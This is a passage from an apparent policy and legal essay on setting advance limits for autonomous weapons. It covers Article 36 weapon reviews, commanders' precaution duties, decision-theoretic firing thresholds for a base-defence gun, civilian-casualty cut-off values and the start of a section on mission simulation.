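Limits are harder to set for the supply route. Deveraux suggests that the weapons might attack if they detect three or more vehicles together, or a vehicle carrying bulk fuel. Three lorries full of fleeing families or an aid convoy would also meet that condition. The limit seems to depend on only the enemy using the road, which a staff officer would have to verify and which could stop being true within hours. Deveraux also suggests forbidding attacks on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, which would prevent this mistake but also rule out attacks on most supply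 lorries.

Some of his precedents are also weaker than others. For terrain denial, he relies on the long acceptance of mines, though he acknowledges that they sometimes hit civilians. The Department of Defense's directive does not cover mines, so their use is also weak evidence of what the directive would permit for a weapon that moves and searches.

Accountability would also be difficult in the hunting mission. Deveraux expects that many strikes would go unobserved and that headquarters might struggle to assess damage promptly. An investigation cannot begin until somebody learns that a weapon hit the wrong thing. His other safeguards come from the staff that plans the mission and the commander who authorises it. He does not propose an independent review of the limits before launch.

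### Narrow tasks and recognisable threats

The older limits worked best where the description of the target excluded almost everyone else. A fast, low track heading for a warship in the open ocean is probably a missile, and something that sounds like a submarine in deep water is a submarine. On a road, a soldier's vehicle and a farmer's may share the features a sensor can measure, such as size, heat and speed. Planners can demand a closer match, but a civilian driving a captured or surplus military lorry would still fit the description. An enemy who learns which features the weapon detects can also avoid them.

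It also helped that the surroundings changed slowly, or that somebody could respond to changes. Friendly submarines could stay away from a CAPTOR minefield because their crews knew where it was. Civilians in a town don't know that a loitering weapon has a boundary around their street, and nobody can be sure where they will go. An Aegis crew can reset its doctrine as traffic increases, but nobody can update the limits of a weapon that has lost contact.

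Patriot had many of these advantages, including a narrow task and trained operators, yet it shot down two friendly aircraft in one short campaign. Limits can therefore fail even in favourable conditions, either because of a wrong classification or because two rules combine in a way nobody expected.

Losing the supervisor may matter less than it seems in the seconds before a missile launch. Hawley finds that people are very poor at watching an automatic system and stepping in at the right moment, and Deveraux argues that the important human work on defensive systems happens before the engagement. But people at the controls also made it possible to change the rules between engagements. Commanders altered Patriot's settings after the Tornado, though badly, and the Air Force halted Patriot's independent firing after the F-18. If a force loses contact with fifty loitering weapons that all carry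 the same faulty description, it can't correct the other forty-nine after the first mistake, even if it finds out about it.

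## What can a legal adviser settle before a mission?

Well before a mission, the lawyer can advise on whether the weapon itself is lawful and which kinds of target it may attack. Other legal questions depend on facts not yet known, such as who will be near the target. For those, the lawyer can only suggest limits that make an unlawful attack unlikely.

Three provisions of Additional Protocol I bring lawyers into these decisions at different times. Article 36 requires states to review new weapons, usually long before any mission. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Article 57 lists the precautions people must take when planning or deciding on an attack. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, according to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). The United States and Israel are not parties, but the United States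 accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law, and its Law of War Manual also requires commanders to take feasible precautions.

### Reviewing the weapon

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state must not field the weapon if every use would be unlawful, and must set conditions on its use if only some would be. An expert team should therefore start from these conditions. For example, if reviewers cleared a weapon for attacking lorries only in open desert, the team can't make its use in a town lawful by shortening the mission.

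Reviewers mainly ask whether the weapon causes superfluous injury and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), US military lawyers Cherry and Johnson argue that autonomy has little bearing on the rule against superfluous injury. A weapon designed to injure with fragments that X-rays can't detect is unlawful whether a person or a computer picks the target. Cherry and Johnson also argue that a weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if nobody could use it lawfully anywhere. A weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians might still pass, because a force could use it lawfully on the high seas or in an uninhabited desert.

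On that reading, a review will rarely rule out an autonomous weapon altogether, so most of the legal work falls to the people who decide where to use it.

Many states seem to skip the review. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. Among states outside the Protocol, only the United States and Israel are known to do so. The United States treats its reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say the duty is arguably customary, which would make it binding on the United States too.

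Buchan sees problems with that claim, partly because so few states do the reviews. But he thinks states must still check a weapon before fielding it, because they can't otherwise meet their duty under the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. That duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which also covers earlier stages of development and other branches of international law.

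### Advising the commander

Article 82 gives commanders access to legal advice, but it does not give the adviser a veto. Cherry and Johnson describe the six-phase US targeting process. In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or changes a planned attack, and judges whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The commander may approve an autonomous weapon only if reasonably convinced, in good faith, that the harm would not be excessive. A lawyer can explain the rule and point out what the staff has failed to find out, but the commander has to make that judgment.

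An advance control directive should also record the assumptions behind its legal advice. A lawyer's note that a mission is lawful is of little use to a commander who doesn't know what the lawyer assumed. If the advice depends on a village having been evacuated, the directive should state this so that the commander can tell when the advice no longer holds. The lawyer must also be free to give an unwelcome answer, which is one reason recent changes to the US judge advocates matter.

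Legal advice can also affect an autonomous weapon through the rules of engagement. Cherry and Johnson explain that these rules can restrict the weapon's targets, range, munitions and time over an area. A commander can use them to forbid even an attack that the lawyer considers legal.

### What the team can decide early

Protected places are among the easier matters to settle. The staff can list hospitals, dams and historic buildings, and engineers can load the coordinates into the machine. The list is fairly reliable because buildings don't move, but an aid organisation can open a clinic overnight, so the lawyer should ask when someone last checked the list.

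The type of target is harder to settle in advance. The Protocol defines a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use, and requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank or a warship is military by nature, so a lawyer can approve it as a type of target early with some confidence. A commercial truck becomes a target through its use, which may change from one trip to the next. Cherry and Johnson acknowledged in 2020 that autonomous systems could not yet distinguish a civilian truck from the same truck in military service.

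Approving a type of target also involves more than one decision. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the steps. People first decide which class of persons or objects they may lawfully attack. They then choose a method for sorting potential targets into that class, and the features the method will use. People or software classify and locate a particular person or object only after these steps.

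Lawyers may see the class of target a weapon is meant to attack without seeing the features it uses to identify that class. In Deveraux's plan for closing a supply route, the class might be enemy convoys, while the weapon looks for three or more vehicles together. Approving attacks on enemy convoys does not mean approving attacks on any group of three or more vehicles, so to advise properly, the lawyer has to read the description the weapon will use.

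The military advantage of an attack depends on the state of the battle. Destroying ammunition lorries may matter a great deal while the brigade they supply is fighting. If the brigade withdraws during the night, the same attack may achieve little, and civilian harm that was acceptable at dusk may be excessive by morning. The team can set an hour for the machine to stop, but it can't reliably judge beforehand the value of an attack that depends on what the enemy does next.

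The presence of civilians raises a similar difficulty. US staffs estimate civilian harm with models that combine a weapon's performance with conditions at the time of use. Cherry and Johnson note that the staff must redo these estimates when conditions change. A team planning for a machine out of contact could instead assume that the road is as busy as it has ever been, and approve the attack only if the harm would still not be excessive. The team would still have to judge how much harm is too much. Lawyers resist reducing that judgement to a number, and experts given the same facts may disagree.

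Surrender is the hardest case to plan for. When a lawyer approves attacks on members of an armed group, the approval excludes anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Nobody can list those people beforehand, so the weapon would have to recognise a white flag or a crew climbing out of a tank with their hands up. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a minimum ethical standard for autonomous weapons that Australian researchers proposed in 2018. It would require a weapon to avoid protected objects and respect signals of surrender. If engineers can't build a weapon that does this reliably, a lawyer can advise using it only against targets with nobody aboard, such as incoming missiles.

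Article 57 also requires attackers to give civilians effective advance warning if possible. The team can arrange this before launch, for example by announcing that a road is closed, although the enemy will hear the announcement too. Civilians who stay on the road after the warning don't become lawful targets.

### Calling off an attack

Article 57 also requires that an attack be called off once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Cherry and Johnson write that the commander's approval is valid only as long as the attack remains proportionate, up to the moment it happens. They place the duty to call off the attack on the commander. This is consistent with the Law of War Manual, which they quote as stating that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not on weapons.

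This duty is hard to apply when the weapon is out of contact. Suppose headquarters learns at noon that an aid convoy will use the road at one o'clock, and the weapon will keep searching until two. The commander knows the attack should stop but cannot stop it. If headquarters never hears about the convoy, nothing has "become apparent" to anyone there, and on a narrow reading the duty never arises. A force could then avoid the duty by choosing a weapon that sends back no information.

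Other parts of Article 57 weigh against that reading. Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians and take feasible precautions when they choose weapons and tactics. A commander who sends a weapon out of contact, when one with a working link would have done the job, may already have broken the rule. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law does not require a radio link that the enemy is jamming. Commanders are also judged on the information they had at the time. A directive that records what the team knew, and when, would help an investigator apply that standard.

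A loitering weapon may be impossible to recall for hours. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it lands soon after it is fired. The lawyer should therefore ask how much time could pass between the last contact with the weapon and its last possible attack, and what could change in the target area during that time. The team could shorten that time or require the weapon to regain contact before it attacks. It could also give the weapon conditions for breaking off.

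Cherry and Johnson see no legal objection to a machine that assesses precautions itself, provided the commander is reasonably certain that it can. Such certainty may be realistic for a simple check, such as whether a vehicle has tracks, but it is much less realistic for recognising an aid convoy whose markings are covered in dust.

### The dispute over timing

Cherry and Johnson think tight limits largely resolve these worries. In their view, the machine never needs to judge proportionality, because the commander does so and then restricts the weapon, for example by time, area, battery life or type of target. They point to weapons that attack only radars, ships or incoming munitions, and they expect commanders to use autonomous weapons where civilians are unlikely to be present or where precautions have dealt with the risk.

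In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016) compares a landmine with Phalanx, a system that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a warship. Neither can distinguish a fighter from a civilian. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but Phalanx has not caused a similar outcry, because hardly anything except an attacking missile will set it off.

Corn also expects more capable autonomous weapons to be developed, and would allow a force to field them only after validating that they comply with the law about as reliably as soldiers do. He does not ask for certainty, because commanders already send out soldiers who use their own judgement, and no amount of training guarantees that every soldier will obey the law.

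The comparison with soldiers is weaker for a machine under an advance directive, because a soldier can depart from a plan that no longer fits the situation.

Those who want people involved closer to the attack can also appeal to Article 57. Cherry and Johnson cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who notes that the duty to take all feasible precautions could mean keeping a person in or on the loop whenever possible. They reply that one could say the same of any weapon that extra safeguards would improve. That is a good reply to a call to ban autonomous weapons as a class, but it is weaker in a particular case, because the duty does apply to every weapon. If a data link is available and the staff leaves it off to save trouble, the commander should have to explain why supervision was not feasible.

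Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, worry that people may lose their role in legally significant decisions even when software only makes recommendations. They examined the reported use of such software by Israeli forces since October 2023 and argue that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort oversight. Assaad and Dorsey want human control at every stage of targeting, including the engagement. They doubt that engineers can build proportionality safeguards into a system, or that simulations can fully reproduce the changing conditions of battle. If they are right, a judgement made before a mission can't replace one made close to the attack.

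Wolf argues that people must take precautions to verify targets at every stage, so a careless choice of features weeks earlier can itself be a legal failing. But he also considers human oversight essential, and he is writing about decision-support software rather than autonomous weapons. His argument makes the team's early work more important, but it doesn't show that this work would be enough on its own.

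The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Cherry and Johnson thought it unlikely that autonomous systems would soon be able to assess proportionality in a crowded city, and few of their critics' concerns apply to a missile over the open ocean. The hard cases are in between, such as a road outside a town or a harbour with fishing boats. A limit on time and area can replace a later judgement only if the facts it is based on will stay true until the mission ends. The lawyer can ask the staff to show this, such as with several weeks of traffic records for the same road at the same hour, and advise against the mission if they can't.

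### What the lawyer has to know about the machine

Buchan writes that reviewers need a "good grasp" of the weapon but don't have to be technical experts. They must understand how its developers trained it and be able to interpret test results and computer models. In practice, they have to work closely with engineers, and sometimes with the company that built the system. If the system uses a neural network, which is software that learns patterns from data, even its developers can't always explain why it produced a particular result. When they can't, the lawyer has to rely on the system's test results, so the test conditions are legally important.

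Klaudia Klonowska, who studies military AI and international law, said in an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026) that users need to know, for example, if software fails to identify targets properly in the rain. For a mission on a particular road, the lawyer might ask whether the testers used similar roads and similar civilian vehicles, and what the software did when it was wrong. A high average score won't be enough if most of the errors involved vehicles that are common on that road, such as farm lorries.

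Buchan accepts that a commander in the field can review a new weapon, probably with a legal adviser. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations, went further and concluded that the adviser's advice could replace a formal review. Buchan doubts that this would work for complex AI, because a field commander may have no technical experts to consult. Devitt's team would include technologists and simulation experts, which partly addresses this concern. But a team that reviewed a weapon while planning a mission would be judging a tool it already wanted to use.

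### Does decision-support software need a weapon review?

Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, but its drafters did not define these terms, so lawyers can disagree about whether it covers software that only makes recommendations. A blog post on the website of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) said that people frequently overlook decision aids, and questioned whether the law justifies focusing on weapons. Klonowska had already argued in *Article 36* (2022) that such software can play a critical role in the long chain of decisions behind an attack, even if it never carries one out.

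Assaad and Dorsey apply Article 36 to this software and identify three problems. Civilian developers may have designed it for another purpose. Learning software may change after the review. Users may also find new tasks for it. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video and later helped with targeting, which a review of the original tool would not have covered.

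Reviewing all software that supports military decisions may be impractical. It would include even a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel, and few states manage to review even their weapons. States might more easily review only software that helps decide whom to attack or estimate how much civilian harm to expect. That would probably include the planning software Devitt has in mind.

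Even a thorough review would leave many questions unanswered. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, software that Israel reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have satisfied Article 36. In their view, the problem is how people use such systems, especially when the software produces targets faster than anyone can examine them.

Updates are a further problem. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners to describe how people keep modifying and retraining these systems during use. She argues that the promise of gradual improvement can hide lasting shortcomings and make uncertainty seem normal. In her interview with the University of Amsterdam, she said that militaries usually can't test updated systems adequately and that a small code change can have large consequences.

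Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 commits the country to Article 36 reviews. The article on The Cove also proposes a published rule on when an update to decision-support software requires a new review. Such a rule would have to separate minor repairs from important changes, which is difficult if small changes can have large effects. An advance directive could use a stricter rule, because it covers only one mission. It could name the software version that the team tested, and lapse if anyone installs another.

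### Thirty seconds for legal advice

The article on The Cove describes a hypothetical scene in which software recommends a target to an Australian commander at 2:47 in the morning. A coalition partner supplied the software, and the partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits. The software reports a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

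The commander asks the lawyer whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's. The lawyer pauses for two seconds before answering. The commander checks one point with the partner's staff and authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

To prepare for such a moment, the article suggests five questions that a legal officer could work through with the commander:

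1. Can they tell that the target is lawful from evidence other than the AI's output?
2. Is the attack proportionate, given the estimate of civilian harm?
3. Where did the data come from, and are there warnings about it, such as a recent update to the model?
4. Do Australia's own rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever the partner's standard?
5. What would the lawyer ask with ten more seconds?

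The scene is invented, so it can't show how often commanders face such deadlines, but its questions suggest how to divide the legal work. A lawyer could study the rules of engagement and the origin of the data before the shift began, then look for independent evidence during the sixteen hours of surveillance. Only the final checks on proportionality and on whether anything had changed would have to wait for the last ninety seconds. A lawyer who hadn't prepared could do little in thirty seconds except ask whether someone else had done the work.

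When an autonomous weapon is out of contact, the lawyer doesn't get even those thirty seconds. The team should therefore address the fifth question during planning, while it still has time to look for the answer.

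## How does a decision scientist turn judgement into parameters?

A commander may want a weapon to be "reasonably sure" before it fires. A machine can't apply that phrase until somebody replaces it with a number, or with a test it can perform with its sensors. The decision scientist on Devitt's team would help do this by asking the commander and the specialists how likely various events are and how bad each kind of mistake would be, checking that the answers are consistent, and working out what limits follow from them.

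If the law forbids an attack on a medical helicopter, no calculation about the safety of a base can make the attack permissible. The methods below therefore apply only to choices the law leaves open, such as whether a lawful weapon should wait for a second sensor to confirm a threat.

### Asking for probabilities and values

This example and its numbers are invented for illustration. A military base next to a town expects attacks by small explosive drones. The base has an automatic gun that can shoot them down when there is no time to ask anyone. Birds, hobby drones and light aircraft also fly nearby.

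The team first needs to know how many of the objects near the base are hostile. The decision scientist would ask the intelligence officer how many of the next 100 objects that come within three kilometres will be hostile drones. The team can check the answer later, which it couldn't do with a vaguer question such as "How likely is an attack?" Asking for the lowest and highest plausible figures before the best guess helps, because people tend to stay close to the first number they name.

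If the officer hesitates, the scientist can offer a choice between two imaginary bets. The officer wins a prize in the first if the next object is hostile, and in the second if a ball drawn blindly from a bag of 100 is red. The scientist changes the number of red balls until the officer has no preference between the bets. If that happens at 10 red balls, the officer's probability is 10 percent. When several specialists take part, they should write down their answers before they talk, so that the most senior person doesn't set the figure for everyone.

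The scientist then checks the 10 percent against the officer's other answers. Suppose the officer also thinks that a third of the objects come at night, and that 20 percent of the night objects and 10 percent of the daytime objects are hostile. Together these give an overall figure of about 13 percent, so the officer has to change at least one answer.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, so the scientist can also test the officer's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match what actually happens. If the officer is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the statements they call 90 percent likely turn out to be true. The scientist can check this against the officer's past forecasts, and engineers can test software in the same way. If a classifier reports 95 percent confidence that each of 200 objects in a trial is a threat, and only 150 are, the team should treat its "95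 percent" as 75 percent.

No later event can show whether a value was correct, so the scientist asks the commander to compare two mistakes. One is a missed threat, where a hostile drone gets through. In this example, most would hit empty ground or protective walls, but a few would kill someone. The other is a wrongful engagement, where the gun fires at something harmless and may bring down a light aircraft or drop wreckage on houses. The commander judges one wrongful engagement as bad as 50 missed threats.

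### When should the gun fire?

Let *p* be the probability that an object is a threat. Count a missed threat as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful engagement as *R* units. Holding fire does harm only if the object is a threat, so its expected harm is *p*. Firing does harm only if the object is harmless, so its expected harm is *R* × (1 − *p*). Firing is the better choice when

*R* × (1 − *p*) < *p*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / (*R* + 1).

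With *R* at 50, the gun should fire only if the probability of a threat exceeds 50/51, or about 98 percent.

The scientist can also use the formula in reverse to check the commander's answers. Someone who is willing to fire at a probability of *p* treats a wrongful engagement as at most *p* / (1 − *p*) times as bad as a missed threat. At 90 percent, that is 9 times. A commander who chose a ratio of 50 but would also fire at 90 percent has given two incompatible answers and needs to reconsider them.

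The decision scientist next works out how likely it is that an alert from a sensor indicates a real threat. Suppose the sensor detects 95 percent of threats and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless objects. If 100 of 1,000 objects are threats, the sensor flags 95 of them, along with 45 of the 900 harmless objects, so 95 of its 140 alerts, or about 68 percent, are correct. This figure is below 95 percent because harmless objects outnumber threats.

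The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write *b* for the share of objects that are threats, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

probability of a threat after an alert = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

If only 2 percent of objects are threats, the same sensor flags 19 threats and 49 harmless objects out of 1,000, so an alert has a 28 percent chance of being correct. Alerts are much less reliable in a quiet week because fewer of the objects are threats.

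A second sensor with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. Both sensors flag a threat with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and a harmless object with probability 0.05 × 0.05. If 10 percent of objects are threats, an object flagged by both sensors has a 97.6 percent chance of being a threat. This is still below the 98 percent threshold, so the gun should hold fire.

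But if a single trick fools both sensors, the second adds nothing, and the probability stays at 68 percent. Partial dependence also makes the second alert weaker evidence. If the second sensor wrongly flags 15 percent, instead of 5 percent, of the harmless objects that have already fooled the first, two alerts mean a 93 percent chance of a threat. Devitt cites Waymo's self-driving cars, which combine radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) so that each sensor offsets the others' errors. She warns that this reasoning requires independent sources of evidence, and that an inventive enemy could plant false signs across several types of data at once.

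### Changing the numbers

Sensitivity analysis means changing each input to see whether the decision changes. The team learns which estimates it has to get right. The commander's figure of 50 is an obvious input to vary.

| How many times as bad a wrongful engagement is | Fire only above | Are two independent alerts enough if 10% of objects are threats? | Share of threats above which two alerts are enough |
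|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.2% | Yes | 5.2% |
| 50 | 98.0% | No | 12.2% |
| 200 | 99.5% | No | 35.7% |

The sensors' error rates also matter, and the false-alarm rate matters more than the rate of missed threats. Even if both sensors detected every threat, two alerts would mean only a 97.8 percent chance of a real threat, which is still too low. Cutting the false-alarm rate alone from 5 to 4 percent would raise the chance to 98.4 percent, and the gun could fire. The team should focus on the false-alarm rate and check whether the trials included enough birds and light aircraft to measure it to within one percentage point.

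The officer's estimate of 10 percent is also uncertain. If the true share of threats could be from 5 to 15 percent, the probability that an object is a threat after two alerts is between 95.0 and 98.5 percent, and the threshold falls inside that range. Devitt suggests giving commanders a range because its width shows how uncertain the estimate is, but she adds that they also need to know how the values are distributed. If 5 percent of objects are hostile on most days and 40 percent are during a raid, an average of 10 percent describes neither situation. She also cites research that uncertainty can make commanders delay, and that training beforehand in handling uncertainty can help them decide faster under pressure.

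The table also shows how easily someone could manipulate the result. Two alerts are just enough to permit firing if a wrongful engagement is 40 times as bad as a missed threat. A commander who wanted the gun to fire on two alerts would only have to say 40 instead of 50, and the two figures sound equally reasonable. The team should therefore record the commander's figure before anyone calculates what it allows.

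### From the calculation to an order

Since two alerts aren't enough, the team needs another way to defend the base. It could add a third independent sensor. Three alerts would mean a 99.9 percent chance of a threat, or 99.3 percent if only 2 percent of objects are threats. But all three sensors would flag only about 86 percent of real threats, so the gun wouldn't fire at the other 14 percent. The base could instead close the airspace to hobby drones, which would raise the share of threats among the remaining objects. It could also use a jammer. Wrongly jamming a drone usually does less harm than wrongly shooting at it, so the commander could accept a lower threshold.

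So far the gun could only fire or hold fire, but often it could also refer the decision to an operator. Suppose the delay from referral does, on average, a tenth as much harm as a missed threat, and the operator always identifies the object correctly. Referral then has an expected harm of 0.1. It is better than holding fire whenever the probability of a threat is above 10 percent, and better than firing whenever that probability is below 99.8 percent. Nearly every alert should therefore go to the operator while the link works, and the 98 percent threshold matters only when nobody can answer in time.

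Real operators make mistakes, which narrows that range. CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the US Navy and is unrelated to CNAS, reported that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties from US operations in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA argued for moving some critical decisions to earlier stages of targeting. From 2009, forces in Afghanistan used surveillance before an operation to learn what normal civilian activity looked like, and CNA's analysis suggested that such measures reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. A team defending the base could use similar records to estimate how many harmless objects to expect.

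The machine can also help to check that estimate. If 10 percent of objects are threats, each sensor should flag about 14 objects in 100. If 2 percent are, it should flag about 7. The gun can count its own alerts, so the team could turn the calculation into orders like these:

- Never fire at an object that is broadcasting a medical or civil aircraft signal, whatever the calculated probability.
- While the link works, send every alert to the operator.
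- If no operator can answer in time, fire only when all three sensors flag the object and it is inside the defended zone.
- Stop firing without approval if any sensor's share of alerts, over the last 200 objects, falls outside the range the team tested.
- Stop firing without approval in fog, or after any change to the software.

The first order is a prohibition and has no threshold. The last two protect the calculation's assumptions, because an alert is much less useful once those assumptions fail.

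### Finding the parameters that nobody thought of

A calculation can only cover the questions someone has asked. The drone example, for instance, left out how much ammunition the gun carries and what the gun should do if an enemy tries to take control of it. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a CNA study for the US Navy, contains a list that can help a team notice such gaps.

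They collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, including military doctrine, papers on self-driving cars, and publications by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates and any concerns that were unrelated to autonomy or that nobody could measure or act on, which left 565 "risk elements" in 13 categories. They wrote each one as a question. Engineers can turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders can use them as a checklist before a mission. The commander's military lawyer, with help from technical and operational specialists, would pick out the relevant questions.

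Several of the questions correspond directly to parameters in the drone example. One is whether an operator can set a minimum confidence level below which the machine must seek approval. Others are whether anyone knows the false positive and false negative rates, and whether the machine can be made to check in and wait for an acknowledgement. A group of questions about lost communications lists options such as continuing the last task, circling, returning to base, calling on an insecure channel, self-destructing, or making no targeting decisions. Another question is about reducing the autonomy of platforms that carry more ammunition, since they can do more damage before anyone stops them.

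Stumborg and colleagues left the list unranked because the importance of a risk depends on the mission, and they found that the number of documents mentioning a risk was a poor guide to its importance. Only two of the documents mentioned a machine's ability to recognise surrender, which can matter enormously. The list also doesn't always indicate which answer is the safe one. For example, one question is whether a machine can engage a target without an operator's validation if the target isn't on a preplanned list. A team defending a ship might want a different answer from a team attacking a road.

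A team also can't reduce every risk it finds, because time and money run out. Stumborg and colleagues point out that any risk the developers leave unsolved passes to the commander who receives the weapon. The commander must then reduce the risk, accept it, or not use the weapon. If a directive recorded which of these the commander chose for each relevant question, a reviewer could see what the team had considered, but not whether it had chosen well.

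### Casualty limits and who approves a strike

Armed forces have also made numerical estimates of civilian harm, mostly to decide who must approve a strike. A US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), documented the policy for making these estimates and managing lists of protected places. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), described its own method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework.

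US forces then compared the estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike was likely to kill more civilians than this, the strike commander had to appeal to a higher authority. According to Defense Daily, that could be the commander of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president.

The number varied from war to war. Neta Crawford, citing documents released by WikiLeaks, wrote in a WBUR commentary (2016) that it was 30 after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that strikes at that level needed authorisation from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President Bush. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017), the number for Afghanistan was zero because civilian deaths harmed relations with the Afghan government, and politics explained the differences between regions.

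*New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (Military Times, 2016) reports that officials described a sliding scale for acceptable civilian casualties, based on the target's value and location. The Pentagon had also let the general running the war approve some riskier strikes that previously needed Central Command's permission, because targets could disappear while he waited. *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* (BuzzFeed News) reports that there was no clear-cut way to set the cut-off value for civilian casualties, and that personnel often relied on subjective assessments.

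The Pentagon dropped these values from its doctrine in 2018 and later listed their removal among the lessons reflected in its revised instruction, as Defense Daily reported. But a force can still refer decisions on riskier strikes to more senior people without using a fixed number. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, describes procedures for presenting attacks to more senior commanders when the risk of incidental harm is higher.

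An approval threshold normally determines who must give permission for an attack. A pilot whose target exceeds it can call headquarters, but a machine that is out of contact can't, so the threshold would determine whether the attack went ahead. The team would therefore have to write it as a limit above which the machine breaks off the attack, and get senior approval before launch for any harm the directive allows below that limit.

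### Do numbers displace judgement?

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that the cut-off value was an attempt to turn an inherently qualitative judgement into a number. Commanders must judge proportionality case by case, and she argues that absolute numbers cannot settle it in advance. In her view, the judgement is meant to be difficult because lives depend on it.

She also writes that a commander's judgement may stay close to an early casualty estimate even when new information points elsewhere, and that commanders who repeatedly follow a system's recommendations may lose the ability to make the assessment themselves. Commanders may also come to treat a limit on civilian deaths as an allowance. Dorsey cites a report in *+972 Magazine* in which an Israeli operator claimed that the army could bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, and accept 20 civilian deaths,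 "even without special permission".

Dorsey is mainly concerned with AI software that produces many estimates quickly. An expert team with several weeks to prepare would be under less time pressure, but her objection still applies because an advance directive fixes the judgement before anyone knows the facts of the particular attack.

Commanders make these trade-offs whether or not they write them down. A commander who fires at 90 percent confidence accepts one wrongful engagement for every nine correct ones. If the figure isn't written down, a lawyer can't question it and a superior can't compare it with the figure used at another base.

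A standard expressed in words can obscure the same trade-off. In 2013 President Obama announced that the United States would not authorise a lethal strike against a terrorist without "near-certainty" that it would harm no civilians. Two people could agree to that standard and still disagree about whether 97.6 percent meets it. The White House later acknowledged that it was not applying the standard to the bombing in Iraq and Syria, PBS reported.

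Written estimates also let a force learn from its mistakes. Defense Daily quoted the argument that recalibrating the process could correct US estimates of civilian casualties if they were systematically too low. If they were too high, better estimates would let commanders carry out strikes they had wrongly rejected. A force can do this only if it keeps the estimates and finds out what happened.

This reply is more convincing for probabilities than for values. A team can check a false-alarm rate against events, but it has no such check on the judgement that a wrongful engagement is 50 times as bad as a missed threat. Proportionality is even harder to quantify, because military advantage has no natural unit. The team can partly meet Dorsey's objection by using calculations to decide whether an object is a threat, and explaining its proportionality judgement in words alongside the casualty estimate.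 But a machine out of contact can't weigh those reasons, so somebody still has to turn them into a fixed limit.

### Who decides how bad a mistake would be?

In the drone example, the commander chose the figure of 50. The decision scientist shouldn't choose it, because they can show that two answers conflict but have no special knowledge of how to weigh a pilot's life against a soldier's. Devitt gives the commander a large role, since the directive records the commander's risk preferences and values. The commander knows the area and will have to answer for the result. But the commander's own soldiers are on the base, which gives the commander a reason to let the gun fire too readily, and nobody on the team represents the people in the town.

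The history of the cut-off values suggests that states already make part of this decision. Allowing no expected civilian deaths in Afghanistan but some in Iraq was a political choice about those wars. States can also set limits stricter than the law. In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, published by Savage, the Pentagon described its standards for reducing civilian casualties as often much more restrictive than the law of war. Someone must also decide whom to count. In the same answers, the Pentagon treated people who provided services to an armed group without fighting as non-combatants, and said it would generally count them in its estimates.

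The state could sensibly set a minimum and let the commander decide whether to be stricter. If the minimum were 50, a commander next to a busy airfield could choose 200, but nobody could choose 20 to get more use out of a weapon. A higher figure lets more drones through, which puts the soldiers on the base at greater risk. The state should have to accept responsibility for that risk as well.

The scientist will still influence the answer through the wording of the question. The scientist could ask a commander how many missed drones are as bad as one downed aircraft, or how many soldiers' lives the base should risk to avoid shooting that aircraft down, and the two answers may conflict. The scientist should ask both questions, show the commander any conflict, and record the questions and answers in the directive.

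## What can simulation show before a mission?

The decision scientist's calculations need numbers, such as how often a sensor flags a harmless object, and a force can't wait for real attacks to collect them. A simulation expert can estimate some of these numbers beforehand by simulating the mission thousands of times. The results apply to the real mission only as far as the simulated road, weather and enemy resemble the real ones, so the expert also has to tell the team where they differ.

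### Building the simulation

Combat models generally represent the environment, movement, sensing, communications, decisions and the effects of weapons, as Tolk (2019) explains in *Tutorial on the Engineering Principles of Combat Modeling and Distributed Simulation*. To simulate a loitering weapon that searches a road for supply lorries, the expert would need at least these parts:

- The terrain model contains the road, the trees that hide parts of it, the weather, and the civilians who drive there.
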